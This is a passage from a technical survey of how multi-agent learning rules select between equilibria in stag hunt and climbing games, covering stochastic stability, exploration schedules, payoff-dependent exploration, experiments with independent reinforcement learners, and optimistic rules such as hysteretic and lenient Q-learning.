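James Bergin and Barton Lipman raised a more basic problem in 1996. Counting the mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium shows which one survives only if mistakes are equally likely everywhere. Suppose the ten players slip with probability ε when they are all taking the hare, but with probability ε³ when they are all hunting the stag. Leaving the stag still takes three slips, but their joint probability is now proportional to ε⁹, while that of the eight slips needed to leave the hare is proportional to ε⁸. When ε is small, leaving the stag is therefore less likely, and the stag becomes stochastically stable although no payoff has changed. A suitable choice of rates can make either equilibrium stochastically stable, so a prediction based on mistakes depends on how well the assumed rates are justified.

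In one natural pattern of exploration, agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/T). The temperature T measures how much the agent explores. At a high T it chooses almost at random, and near zero it nearly always takes the better option. A player loses 1 by making a mistake at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium, so mistakes are more common at the stag equilibrium, which would survive only if they were rare there. In this game the long-run probability of each equilibrium is proportional to exp(loss/T), where the loss is what a player loses by a mistake at that equilibrium. At T = 0.5 a pair spends about 98% of its time at the hare equilibrium and 2% at the stag, and the hare's share approaches 100% as T falls.

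The agents' attitude to risk can reverse this. *Entropic* risk-sensitive agents value a gamble at (1/β) ln E[exp(β × payoff)], which is close to the average payoff when β is near zero, above it when β is positive and below it when β is negative. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that games of this type have a single critical value of β. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable when β is above that value, and the equilibrium in the secure action is stochastically stable when β is below it.

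For the payoffs in the running example, the critical value of β is about 0.61. An agent with that β values an even chance of 2 or −2 the same as a certain payoff of 1. The stag equilibrium therefore survives only among agents that are clearly risk-seeking, and a developer might well not want that preference to carry over into other decisions.

### Exploration that starts high and fades

Reinforcement learners usually explore a lot early in training and then reduce exploration towards zero. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, work out what this does in two-player coordination games. They use smooth Q-learning, a continuous model of a standard learning method. Each agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and chooses the action with a probability that rises exponentially with that estimate. It plays many rounds between policy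 updates, so chance in individual rounds averages out.

For two actions the model adds a single term to the replicator dynamics of the previous section:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[D(y) − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

T is again the temperature, and the logarithm is the parameter θ from the first section, so dividing by x(1 − x) gives dθ/dt = D(y) − Tθ. Payoffs push θ up or down, and exploration pulls it back towards zero, where the agent hunts half the time. The pull gets stronger as the agent becomes more certain of its choice.

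Learning stops where the two forces balance, at

x = 1/(1 + exp(−D(y)/T)),

with the same condition for y. Economists call such a point a quantal response equilibrium. Every action has some probability there, and better actions have more. At T = 0 the stable rest points are the ordinary equilibria, and as T grows without limit the only one left has both agents choosing by coin toss. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the learners always converge to rest points in a class of games that includes every two-player coordination game with two actions.

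The running payoffs give D(x) = 4x − 3. If both agents have the same temperature, then x = y at every rest point, and the condition becomes

T = (4x − 3)/ln(x/(1 − x)).

For x between 0.5 and 0.75, the numerator is negative and the denominator positive, so no positive temperature has a rest point there. Above 0.75, the expression rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero, so each positive temperature below that maximum has two rest points in this range. The upper one is stable and is what remains of the stag equilibrium. The lower one is the threshold that two identical agents must exceed to reach the upper one.

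| Temperature T | Hunting rate at the stag rest point | Hunting rate needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.782 |
| 0.2 | 0.992 | 0.829 |
| 0.25 | 0.972 | 0.867 |
| 0.279 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| above 0.279 | none | none |

As the temperature rises, the learners still hunt nearly all the time at their rest point, but the threshold moves up towards it. The two points meet at x ≈ 0.925 and T ≈ 0.279 and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Only the hare rest point remains, where at that temperature each agent hunts about twice in 100,000 rounds. A tiny increase in exploration therefore takes the pair from hunting more than nine times in ten to hardly ever hunting.

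The early collapse is a little surprising, because a partner who hunts 92.5% of the time is well above p*, and hunting still has an expected payoff 0.7 higher than the hare. But each agent's slips reduce the other's advantage from hunting, which makes the other slip more often too. Above the critical temperature, this feedback continues until both agents settle on the hare.

Reducing exploration afterwards doesn't return the agents to hunting stag. The hare rest point exists at every temperature, and the rate of stag hunting there falls from one half at very high T to about 6% at T = 1 and zero at T = 0. Learners that have reached this point follow it as T falls. Leonardos and Piliouras show that this holds whenever p* is above one half in a symmetric coordination game. At every rest point, both agents' hunting rates are either above p* or below one half, so no continuous path joins the two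 groups. The coin-toss point is in the same group as the hare point, and agents that explore heavily enough always end up in that group.

One agent's exploration can cause the collapse by itself. If player 2 doesn't explore at all, it keeps hunting the stag as long as player 1 does so more than 75% of the time. When player 2 always hunts, player 1 hunts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), which falls to 75% at T = 1/ln 3, or about 0.91. Above that temperature, player 2 switches to the hare and player 1 follows. Leonardos and Piliouras state generally that enough exploration by either agent leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium from any starting point, whatever the other agent's exploration policy. In their stag hunt, p* is 0.6. They start the agents close to the stag equilibrium, raise exploration to a peak, then lower it to zero, and the agents end at the hare equilibrium.

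The usual burst of exploration at the start of reinforcement learning can erase the advantage of starting both agents above p* before either has learned anything from it. The scale of the rewards also matters, because the temperature T is in the same units as the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the critical temperature from 0.279 to 2.79, so a routine change in how the developer normalises rewards can determine whether a given amount of exploration is harmless.

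Exploration helps when the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one. It then frees learners from a bad start because it favors the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is also why it ruins a good start in a hard stag hunt. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any factor, however large, there is a game in which a period of exploration multiplies the agents' final payoff by at least that factor, and another in which it divides the payoff by at least as much. If the two players prefer different equilibria, the result can also depend on which of them explores more and when.

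A changing environment can support cooperation that a single round would not. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' behaviour improves or degrades their environment. Without exploration, some starting points lead to lasting defection. Moderate exploration weakens a strong preference for defecting, which helps keep the environment prosperous and makes cooperation more valuable to agents that care enough about the future. At the right level of exploration, the defecting outcome disappears and every starting point leads to cooperation. This is consistent with the stag hunt result, but it means that one cannot assume exploration will have the same direction of effect in another game without working out that game's rest points.

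It takes more exploration to dislodge larger groups from an equilibrium. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, calculate how much exploration Q-learners in games with many actions and randomly drawn payoffs need before all starting points lead to the same result. The amount rises with the number of players and with how closely their payoffs agree. When payoffs agree perfectly, it is roughly twice the amount needed in a zero-sum game with the same number of players. However, random games lack the particular risks of a stag hunt, and the calculation does not show which equilibrium the agents will reach as they explore less.

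### Exploring less when the payoff is good

Bergin and Lipman assumed that players make mistakes less often at the stag equilibrium, which made it survive in their example. An agent that explores less when its own payoff is high can produce this pattern without knowing anything about the game. Pradelski and Young (2012) and Marden, Young and Pao (2014) built learning rules around this idea.

In the 2014 rule every agent is either content or discontent. Let r be its latest payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, let ε be a small number, and let k be a constant at least as large as the number of agents. The rule works as follows:

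- a content agent repeats its action with probability 1 − ε^k, and otherwise tries another;
- a discontent agent picks an action at random;
- a content agent stays content if nothing has changed, and in every other case an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r) and discontent otherwise.

Agents therefore settle more readily for a high payoff than for a low one. In the running example, with c now slightly larger than m, the rescaled payoffs are 1 for hunting together, about 0.75 for the hare and 0 for hunting alone. A single trial is enough to unsettle a content pair at either equilibrium. If one of two hunters tries the hare, the other's payoff falls to 0 and both soon become discontent. If one of two hare-takers tries the stag, its own payoff falls to 0 and its partner's rises a little. When ε is small, that change probably makes the partner discontent too.

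The two equilibria differ in how likely a discontent pair is to settle on them. If both agents happen to hunt in the same round, both get 1 and become content with certainty. If both take the hare, each becomes content with probability ε^0.25, so both do with probability ε^0.5. For small ε, they will usually try again and eventually hunt together. The stag is therefore stochastically stable, even though p* is far above one half. The loss from hunting alone no longer makes the stag easier to leave, because leaving either equilibrium takes one trial.

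Marden, Young and Pao prove that their rule selects the combination of actions with the largest total payoff. In a stag hunt that is always the joint hunt, but in other games it may not be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two cooperators earn 6 together and no other outcome earns more than 5, so the agents would spend most of their time cooperating although each could gain by defecting. Pradelski and Young's rule adds intermediate moods, so that an agent doesn't abandon its action after one surprise. It selects the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, provided the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. In the prisoner's dilemma it would select mutual defection.

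Both guarantees also require that the other agents can always change the payoff of any agent or group. The running example breaks this condition because c exactly equals m. Suppose each agent sees only its own payoffs, and both are content taking the hare. If one tries the stag and becomes discontent, its partner still gets exactly 1 each round and notices nothing. The discontent agent tries actions at random for a while and then settles for the hare again. The pair reaches the stag only if the partner also happens to experiment during that time. Because leaving the hare takes two rare events and leaving the stag takes only one, the hare is the stochastically stable outcome.

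In Zhang and colleagues' version of the rule, a content agent avoids this problem by reacting to any change in the combined actions, but to do so it must see what its partner did. An agent that sees only its own rewards can detect the change only if c differs from m, and in practice the difference would have to be large enough to distinguish from noise in the rewards.

Reducing exploration also slows the agents' escape from the hare equilibrium. In the adjusted example, the long-run share of time they spend there shrinks only in proportion to ε^0.5, so cutting it by a factor of 10 requires cutting ε by a factor of 100. The probability of a trial, which is at most ε² for two agents, then falls by a factor of at least 10,000, and the pair takes correspondingly longer to escape.

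A larger penalty for hunting alone makes this much worse, because it widens the range that the rescaled payoffs have to cover. At g = −98, the hare's rescaled payoff is about 0.99, almost as good as the stag's. The hare's share then shrinks like ε^0.02, so cutting it tenfold requires reducing ε by a factor of 10⁵⁰. The theorem still holds, and the penalty no longer decides which equilibrium wins, but it delays that outcome too long for any training run to make use of the result.

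*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) uses a related rule that favours the worst-off player, and among competing firms this rule selects collusion. Another approach leaves exploration unchanged but makes the updates optimistic, so a hunter gives less weight to rounds in which its partner did not turn up.

### Games that unfold over time

A stag hunt has one decision, but most reinforcement learning problems have many. In a stochastic game, the agents move through a series of states, and their actions determine both their immediate rewards and the next state. Zhang and colleagues extend the selection rules to stochastic games with a fixed number of steps. One part of the learner, the critic, estimates what each combination of actions in each state will eventually be worth to each agent. The other part, the actor, treats these estimates as the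 payoffs of a one-shot game and applies a rule such as log-linear learning or the content-discontent rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimates, which change as the agents learn, eventually converge, and that the procedure then selects the same kind of outcome as the rule does in a one-shot game.

Zhang and colleagues test this on a two-stage stag hunt. Players must hunt together in both stages to earn 3.75 each, and they earn 1 each if both take the hare. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on the hare and the content-discontent rule on the stag. The learners differed only in how they explored, so the test isolates the effect of exploration. But the game is small, and in these runs the critic was given a model of it instead of having to learn from samples. Each agent must also observe the other's actions and store a value for every combination of them,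 which ordinary independent learners do not do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no result on how fast the method converges and that the version that learns from samples is inefficient.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) gives finite-time guarantees for games that continue indefinitely, but it lets the agents send a signal. In each phase of training, every agent picks a complete strategy at random, follows it with small random deviations, and estimates what the strategy earned and what the best reply would have earned. It then broadcasts one bit. An agent that could have done noticeably better reports that it is discontent. Otherwise, it reports that it is content with a probability that rises with what it earned. After enough phases, each agent commits to the strategy it used most often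 when all of them reported being content.

In the one-shot stag hunt this works very well. Suppose an agent with no better reply reports that it is content with probability ½ raised to the power of 2 minus its payoff. Two hunters then always both report that they are content, and two hare-takers both do so a quarter of the time. A mismatched pair never does, because the lone hunter could have done better. About 80% of the unanimous reports therefore follow a joint hunt, after which both agents commit to the stag. The penalty g lowers payoffs in the exploratory rounds but does not change these percentages. A single bit per phase removes the difficulty, but agents with no communication cannot send it.

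In larger games, the method's guarantee requires a lot of exploration even with the bit. Kiremitci and colleagues show that regret, the total shortfall from the best equilibrium, grows only with the logarithm of time, apart from a steady loss caused by random deviations during exploration. The constant in front of the logarithm depends on the number of possible strategies. Two agents with two actions in each of ten states have 1,024 strategies each and about a million combinations. The number of exploratory phases in the guarantee grows at least with the square of the number of combinations, and in this example that square is more than a trillion. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest restricting the agents to a smaller class of strategies in practice, though this may exclude the best equilibrium.

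## What do independent learners do in experiments?

The theory predicts that two programs that start by choosing at random will settle on stag when p* is below one half and on hare when it is above. But actual learners work from noisy samples, and in many games hunting takes a series of well-timed moves. The experiments in this section cover games with p* from about 0.1 to 0.99. The prediction holds well at the top of that range. The theory makes no prediction at exactly one half, and at the bottom of the range its prediction fails in some grid worlds, for reasons that seem to have little to do with trust.

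### Heavy penalties for hunting alone

Tang and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method, on four one-shot stag hunts, using ten random seeds for each. All four games have h = 4, c = 3 and m = 1, but the penalty g is −5, −20, −50 or −100, which makes p* 0.86, 0.95, 0.98 or 0.99 respectively. The agents rarely learned to hunt the stag together, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

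Theory predicts this failure and, if anything, a more complete one. If starting probabilities were uniformly random, the upper bound 1 − p*² would allow the stag in at most 27%, 9%, 4% and 2% of runs, from the mildest game to the harshest. But networks usually start close to even odds, where hunting the stag yields an average reward 2.5 lower than the hare in the mildest game and 50 lower in the harshest. Such a pair can reach the stag only if lucky action samples or unusual initial weights carry it past the threshold p*, a probability of hunting that is at least 0.86 in every game.

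Playing more rounds did not help. In a ten-round version with g = −50, each agent sees what both did in the previous round, so it could learn to hunt only with a partner who has just hunted. Pairs trained with plain PPO earned a total of 20 in every run, the same total two agents get by taking the hare ten times. Hunting in every round would have earned them 80.

### Games that favour neither outcome

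Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, used a much gentler stag hunt, with h = 3, c = 2, m = 1 and g = 0. A player who leaves either equilibrium alone loses 1, so p* is exactly 0.5 and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. They paired three types of agent in every combination, for 50,000 rounds at a time. All three are programs, although two have "human" in their names:

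- An "AI" agent is an ordinary Q-learner that usually takes the action with the higher estimated value. It acts at random 30% of the time at first and 1% of the time by the end.
- An "aware human" knows the payoffs and does not learn. For each of its own actions it works out the partner's best reply, then picks the action that turns out best.
- A "learning human" is a Q-learner that follows prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

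Waldner and colleagues use a pair of aware humans as their baseline. This pair always hunted, but its success isn't evidence about learning, because an aware human assumes that its partner will make the same choice it does. It therefore compares only h with m, and since h is larger in every stag hunt, it would hunt even if g were −100. A learner paired with an aware human soon finds that its partner always hunts, so these pairs also ended up hunting the stag.

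The ordinary Q-learners, the only independent learners here in the usual sense, did worse. When two of them played the one-off game, both settled on the hare. In the repeated game, where each agent can see the last two rounds, they hunted the stag about half the time. That earns each agent 1.5 on average, compared with 3 when both hunt the stag and 1 when both choose the hare.

A p* of 0.5 doesn't explain why the agents settled on the hare in the one-off game. The advantage of hunting is 2y − 1, which favours the stag when y is above one half as much as it favours the hare when y is below it. Without some other influence, about half the runs should have ended at each equilibrium. One possible cause is that the payoff from hunting (3 or 0) varies more than the payoff from the hare (2 or 1). A Q-learner updates its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. If it happens to hunt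 alone several times, it stops hunting and rarely gathers the evidence that would correct its low estimate. It is less likely to underestimate the hare this badly, because the hare's payoff varies less.

The even mixture in the repeated game may come from how the program handles near-ties. When an agent's two estimates differ by less than 0.1, it chooses almost at random. If p* is 0.5, the two actions are equally good against a partner who hunts half the time, so each agent's near-random choices can keep the other's estimates close together.

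The results for learning humans are more puzzling. Loss aversion should make hunting the stag less attractive, because a loss-averse agent dislikes the wide gap between the possible payoffs of 3 and 0. If its reference point is 1.5, the average payoff of random play, prospect theory with these parameters raises the critical belief from 0.5 to about 0.79. Yet in the one-off game, two learning humans reached the stag under two of Waldner and colleagues' three rules for setting the reference point, and settled on an even mixture of stag and hare under the third. A learning human paired with an ordinary Q-learner also reached the stag under two rules, but the hare under the third.

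Besides being loss-averse, the learning human observes its partner's actions and stores a separate value for each combination of actions. Hunting alone therefore doesn't lower its estimate of hunting together, whereas it does for the ordinary Q-learner. This difference may well matter more than loss aversion, but the experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate their effects.

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, studied another game with p* = 0.5. A single setting determined which equilibrium their agents reached. Two agents walk around a 9 × 9 grid and pick up either a stag or a hare. When they meet, they can interact to collect their payoffs. Each agent gets 4 if both have stags and 2 if both have hares. If only one has a stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 2. Hares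 lie close to the starting points and stags in the corners.

These agents are not independent learners either, because in every state the algorithm combines both agents' estimated payoffs into one small game and solves it for both policies together. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, as in the previous section, with added risk aversion. In the experiments, a lower value of the parameter τ makes the agents more risk-averse, although the paper's formal definition has it the other way round. The pair converged on the stag when τ was 0.5 or more, earning a total of nearly 60 per episode, and on the hare when τ was 0.05 or less, earning about 20. A risk-neutral version and one that solves for a Nash equilibrium in every state also converged on the stag, with returns between those two totals.

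Since the payoffs were the same in all these runs, p* as defined so far cannot account for the difference. But that definition assumes agents that care only about their average payoff. Suppose instead that they are entropic agents, as in the previous section, with β = −b, so that a larger b means more risk aversion. In the game of 4, 2, 2 and 0, hunting is then the better choice only if the partner hunts with probability above

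1/(1 + e^(−2b)).

The threshold p* is 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.73 at b = 0.5 and 0.88 at b = 1. Risk aversion therefore moves the threshold in the direction Gonzales and colleagues observed, when p* is calculated from what the agents actually maximise.

### What a grid world adds

In a matrix game, an untrained agent hunts about half the time because hunting is one of only two actions. In a grid world, it has to walk to the stag and arrive together with its partner, which two untrained agents do only by accident. So the agents may never hunt successfully often enough to learn how hunting compares with the alternative.

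*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a 5 × 5 grid with two agents, a stag and two plants, which play the role of the hare. If both agents step onto the stag together, each gets 25. An agent gets 2 from a plant and loses 1 if it meets the stag alone. After receiving any of these payoffs, an agent is frozen until the other has received one too, and then the episode ends. Each agent therefore gets one payoff per episode, as in a matrix game.

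With these payoffs, hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium, although Yasir and colleagues describe foraging that way. Against a partner who hunts half the time, hunting yields 12 on average and a plant yields 2. The critical belief, the probability of the partner hunting above which hunting is the better choice, is 3/26, or about 0.12. The forecast is therefore that agents in the equivalent matrix game will nearly always hunt.

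They varied whether the agents start in fixed or random cells, whether the stag starts in the centre or a random cell, and whether it walks towards the nearest agent or moves at random. They trained pairs of independent PPO learners five times in each of the eight resulting variants. In five variants, the agents almost always hunted together. In the other three they foraged, and their combined reward was at most about 4, compared with 50 for joint hunting. The agents learned to hunt in all four variants where the stag walked towards them, but in only one of the four where it moved at random.

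The risk that a partner won't cooperate does not seem to explain these failures. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single PPO controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward. Risk dominance is irrelevant to this controller because it has no partner, but it failed in the same three variants. The independent learners kept foraging even after 12,000 rounds of training instead of 1,000 and a search for better settings that included rewards for more random behaviour.

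The agents nevertheless learned to hunt, the better outcome, after a first stage of training in which plants gave no reward. They still got far more reward than foragers once plants gave a reward of 2 again. Yasir and colleagues then paired these hunters and the original foragers in every combination and measured each agent's reward. Their results imply that p* is between 0.10 and 0.19 in the three difficult variants. An agent choosing between the two trained policies would therefore face an easy stag hunt, but an untrained agent doesn't yet have a hunting policy to choose.

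A rough calculation suggests why the stag's movement matters. In Yasir and colleagues' game, stepping onto the stag is worthwhile if the partner is more than 12% likely to arrive at the same moment. A partner wandering at random is in any given cell only 4% of the time, but from one step away it moves into the right cell 20% of the time, since it has five possible moves. In those positions hunting is worthwhile before either agent has learned anything, and the agents can then learn to reach such positions. A stag that moves at random makes this harder because neither agent can predict which cell it will enter next. Even the trained hunters earned only 8 to 15 in these variants instead of 25, which means they caught the stag together in roughly 30% to 60% of episodes.

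The same calculation fits Tang and colleagues' Monster-Hunt game, also played on a 5 × 5 grid. Each agent gets a reward of 5 for catching a monster together, −2 for meeting it alone, and 2 for an apple. If each meeting were a one-shot game, p* would be 4/7, or 0.57. An untrained partner one step away from the monster moves onto it only one time in four, so the average reward for hunting is negative even in the most promising positions. The monster also chases the nearest agent, so untrained agents often meet it alone. Plain PPO, versions of PPO with bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, and the best of several parallel runs all failed to find the best joint strategy. Rejecting a good joint action because it does badly with an exploring partner is called relative overgeneralisation, and some learning rules are designed specifically to prevent it.

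Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures in their own game to the complexity of the environment, which they define by how many of its features are random. That count predicts the results only loosely, since the agents failed when only the stag's movement was random but succeeded when its starting cell was random too. The extra randomness may have helped by giving the agents some easy hunts to learn from. The agents start in the two top corners in both variants, and a random starting cell sometimes puts the stag midway between them, two steps from each.

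Timing and distance also change what each outcome is worth. In Gonzales and colleagues' grid, the reward when both agents hunt stag is twice the reward when both choose hare per meeting, but three times as large per episode. If both agents made the same choice in nearly all meetings, those that collected stags met seven or eight times per episode, and those that collected hares met about five times. A critical belief calculated from the payoff table alone would not account for this difference.

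In richer games, a stag hunt may turn into a prisoner's dilemma if betraying the partner brings more reward than continuing the hunt. Tang and colleagues trained two agents on a simplified version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents can surround their prey more easily than one, but the larger can also eat the smaller. The agents began to hunt together occasionally, until one happened to eat the other and received a large immediate reward. Both then became aggressive and eventually kept away from each other.

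Results in this game also depended heavily on the random seed. Plain PPO earned an average of 1.1 per episode, while the best of several parallel runs averaged 3.8 and had about four times as many joint hunts. When Tang and colleagues removed the penalty for losing mass, choosing the best run made no difference, and cooperation almost disappeared.

### Critical belief and outcome compared

The table lists p* for each game, calculated from the game's payoffs for a risk-neutral agent. For the grid worlds, the calculation treats each meeting as a single decision, so p* is only a rough guide.

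| Game and learners | p* | Where they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, one-shot game, PPO, g = −5 | 0.86 | Rarely at the stag |
| The same, g = −20 | 0.95 | Rarely at the stag |
| The same, g = −50 | 0.98 | Rarely at the stag |
| The same, g = −100 | 0.99 | Rarely at the stag, and less often than at g = −5 |
| Tang and colleagues, ten rounds, PPO, g = −50 | 0.98 | Hare in every round |
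| Tang and colleagues, Monster-Hunt, PPO | 0.57 | Below the best joint strategy |
| Waldner and colleagues, one-off game, two Q-learners | 0.5 | Hare |
| Waldner and colleagues, repeated game, two Q-learners | 0.5 | Even mixture |
| Gonzales and colleagues, grid world, joint solver | 0.5 | Stag with little risk aversion, hare with a lot |
| Yasir and colleagues, grid world, PPO, five variants | 0.12 | Mostly stag |
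| Yasir and colleagues, grid world, PPO, three variants | 0.12 | Foraging |

In these results, a high p* is a reliable sign that independent learners will struggle to coordinate, since no unmodified learner regularly reached the stag in a game with p* above one half. A low p* seems to be enough for them to coordinate when they can choose directly between hunting and not hunting, or can easily stumble on a joint hunt, but it doesn't help them find a skill that neither has yet.

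### How people compare

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021) tested more directly whether the size of the stag's basin predicts what people choose. They combined data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. They measured the basin's size, 1 − p*, as the range of beliefs for which hunting the stag is the better choice. People hunted the stag more often as this range grew, and differences in attitudes to risk did not explain the effect. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose the stag.

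People therefore respond to p* more gradually than the theory predicts for untrained programs. Differences in starting beliefs would explain this. If people begin with different estimates of how likely their partner is to hunt, the share whose estimate exceeds p* falls smoothly as p* rises. Untrained programs don't differ in this way, so a small change in payoffs that moves p* across one half can switch nearly every pair from one outcome to the other.

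People also tend to start out optimistic, choosing the stag more often than they would by chance. In both experiments that Silva compared, a clear majority chose the stag in the first round, although the hare was narrowly risk-dominant. The two groups then moved in opposite directions, so basin size does not fully explain people's behavior either. A program has no initial bias toward the stag unless its developer builds one in, so it would be a mistake to expect untrained learners to do as well as people in the same game.

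### How far the evidence goes

Most of these results come from very few runs. Even if ten runs all end at the hare, the true rate of reaching the stag could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That limit rises to 45% for five runs and 63% for three. Tang and colleagues used ten seeds for the matrix games but only three for Monster-Hunt and *Agar.io*, Yasir and colleagues used five, and Gonzales and colleagues used one. Gonzales and colleagues averaged 200 test episodes for some of their other results, but those episodes measure how trained agents behave, not whether another training run would have reached the same equilibrium.

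The choice of payoffs also limits the evidence. Tang and colleagues looked for games in which ordinary training fails, to demonstrate a remedy. In their harshest game, the penalty for hunting alone is a hundred times larger than what an agent gains by joining a hunt instead of taking the hare. Yasir and colleagues chose payoffs that strongly favour hunting. None of the matrix games in the table has a p* between 0.5 and 0.86, a range that includes the running example at 0.75. A moderate penalty is probably more typical of real tasks than a penalty of 100, and in that range differences in starting points, sampling noise and learning rules would affect the result more.

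The studies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of p*, because the algorithm, the size of the game and what the agents can observe often change along with the payoffs from one row of the table to the next. Only Tang and colleagues varied the penalty while keeping the learner fixed, and p* is on the same side of one half in all four of their games. All the main experiments involve just two agents. In a larger group, hunting may need everyone to take part, and a single agent that is still exploring could then make the hunt fail for all the others.

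## Can a different learning rule reach the better equilibrium?

An ordinary learner learns to avoid the stag because it averages over everything its partner does, including random exploration and poor early choices. One way to avoid this is to make exploration depend on payoffs. Another is to keep the rewards and exploration the same and change how the agents learn from their results. Optimistic rules give little weight to bad results, on the assumption that the partner will improve. Opponent-shaping rules account for how an agent's behaviour will change what its partner learns.

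### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced the climbing game in 1998, and researchers still use it to test optimistic rules. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the same payoff. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
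|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, and both would like to play A. But suppose each starts by choosing at random. Averaging each action's payoff over the partner's three choices gives:

| Action | Average for agent 1 | Average for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
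| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Both agents therefore drift towards C. Once agent 2 mostly plays C, agent 1 does better with B, which gives a reward of 6 instead of 5. Agent 2 then does better with B too, which gives 7 instead of 6. The agents stay at B because if either tries A while the other plays B, both receive −30.

This error is relative overgeneralisation. A is the best joint choice but does badly with an exploring partner. In a stag hunt, averaging over a random partner is the same calculation as the test for risk dominance, so untrained agents make the error exactly when the hare is risk-dominant. With three actions, the two calculations can give different results. If A and B were the only actions, A would average −9.5 against a random partner and B would average −11.5. If A and C were the only actions, A would average 5.5 and C would average 2.5. A is therefore risk-dominant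 over both B and C, yet it loses when all three actions are available, because its average then includes the −30, while C's payoff is never below 0.

Agents in larger groups have more exploration to average over. Palmer and colleagues note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ten agents each explore 5% of the time, at least one is exploring in about 40% of rounds.

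### Giving less weight to bad results

An agent could instead judge each action by the best payoff it has ever brought. In the climbing game this makes A worth 11, B worth 7 and C worth at most 6, so both agents choose A. This rule also works in every stag hunt without random payoffs, because h is larger than c and m. The penalty g does not affect the comparison.

*Distributed Q-learning*, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000, can reach the better equilibrium with a one-line change to an ordinary Q-learner. An ordinary Q-learner moves its estimate Q of an action's value part of the way towards each new payoff r. In a one-round game, the distributed version replaces Q with r if r is higher and otherwise leaves Q unchanged. In the running example, if the estimates start low, a single joint hunt raises the estimated value of hunting to 2, and later failures can't lower it.

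Agents can know the best value and still fail to reach it. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, two joint choices pay 10, but both agents receive −100 if they aim for different ones. Each agent sees two actions worth 10 and cannot tell which one its partner will pick. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains the fix, in which each agent also stores the action that last raised its best estimate and keeps playing it. Since both agents receive the same reward, both record their half of the same successful choice. With this addition, the method converges to the best joint policy in games where the agents share a reward, see the full state and face no randomness.

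*Hysteretic Q-learning*, from 2007, is less extreme. In a one-round game, let δ = r − Q be the reward minus the agent's current estimate. The agent adds αδ to its estimate when δ is positive and βδ when δ is negative, with β smaller than α. Setting β equal to α would give ordinary Q-learning, and the rule approaches distributed Q-learning as β goes to 0 and α goes to 1.

It's possible to work out how much optimism a stag hunt requires. If the partner hunts with probability y and the steps are small, the estimate for hunting settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

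αy(h − Q) = β(1 − y)(Q − g).

Solving for Q gives the average payoff against a partner who hunts with odds of y/(1 − y) multiplied by α/β. A hysteretic learner with β one tenth of α therefore treats a partner who hunts half the time as one who hunts ten times in eleven. Against an untrained partner, it prefers the stag if

β/α < (h − c)/(m − g).

The ratio has to be below 1/3 in the running example, below 1/9 at g = −8, and below 1/99 at g = −98. Hysteretic learning can therefore overcome any penalty in principle, but the developer needs some idea of the payoffs to choose β, and an agent with a very small β can barely learn from failure.

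*Lenient learning* makes the agent less optimistic over time. Each action has a temperature T, which falls a little whenever the agent updates that action's estimate. The agent always learns from good surprises but ignores a bad one with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant. On average, ignoring some bad surprises has the same effect as taking smaller steps after all of them, so a lenient learner resembles a hysteretic one whose ratio β/α is e^(−KT) and rises to 1 as T falls. In the running example, KT has to start above ln 3, or about 1.1, for two untrained agents to start learning to hunt the stag. Both must also be hunting the stag more than 75% of the time before the leniency is gone, or they will gradually return to hunting the hare.

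### Random rewards

An optimistic learner treats a bad result as its partner's mistake, but the result may be bad luck that will recur however well the partner plays. To test this, researchers use a version of the climbing game in which both agents choosing B yields 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but a learner that keeps only the best payoff for each action values B at 14 and prefers it to A, which reliably yields 11 when both choose it.

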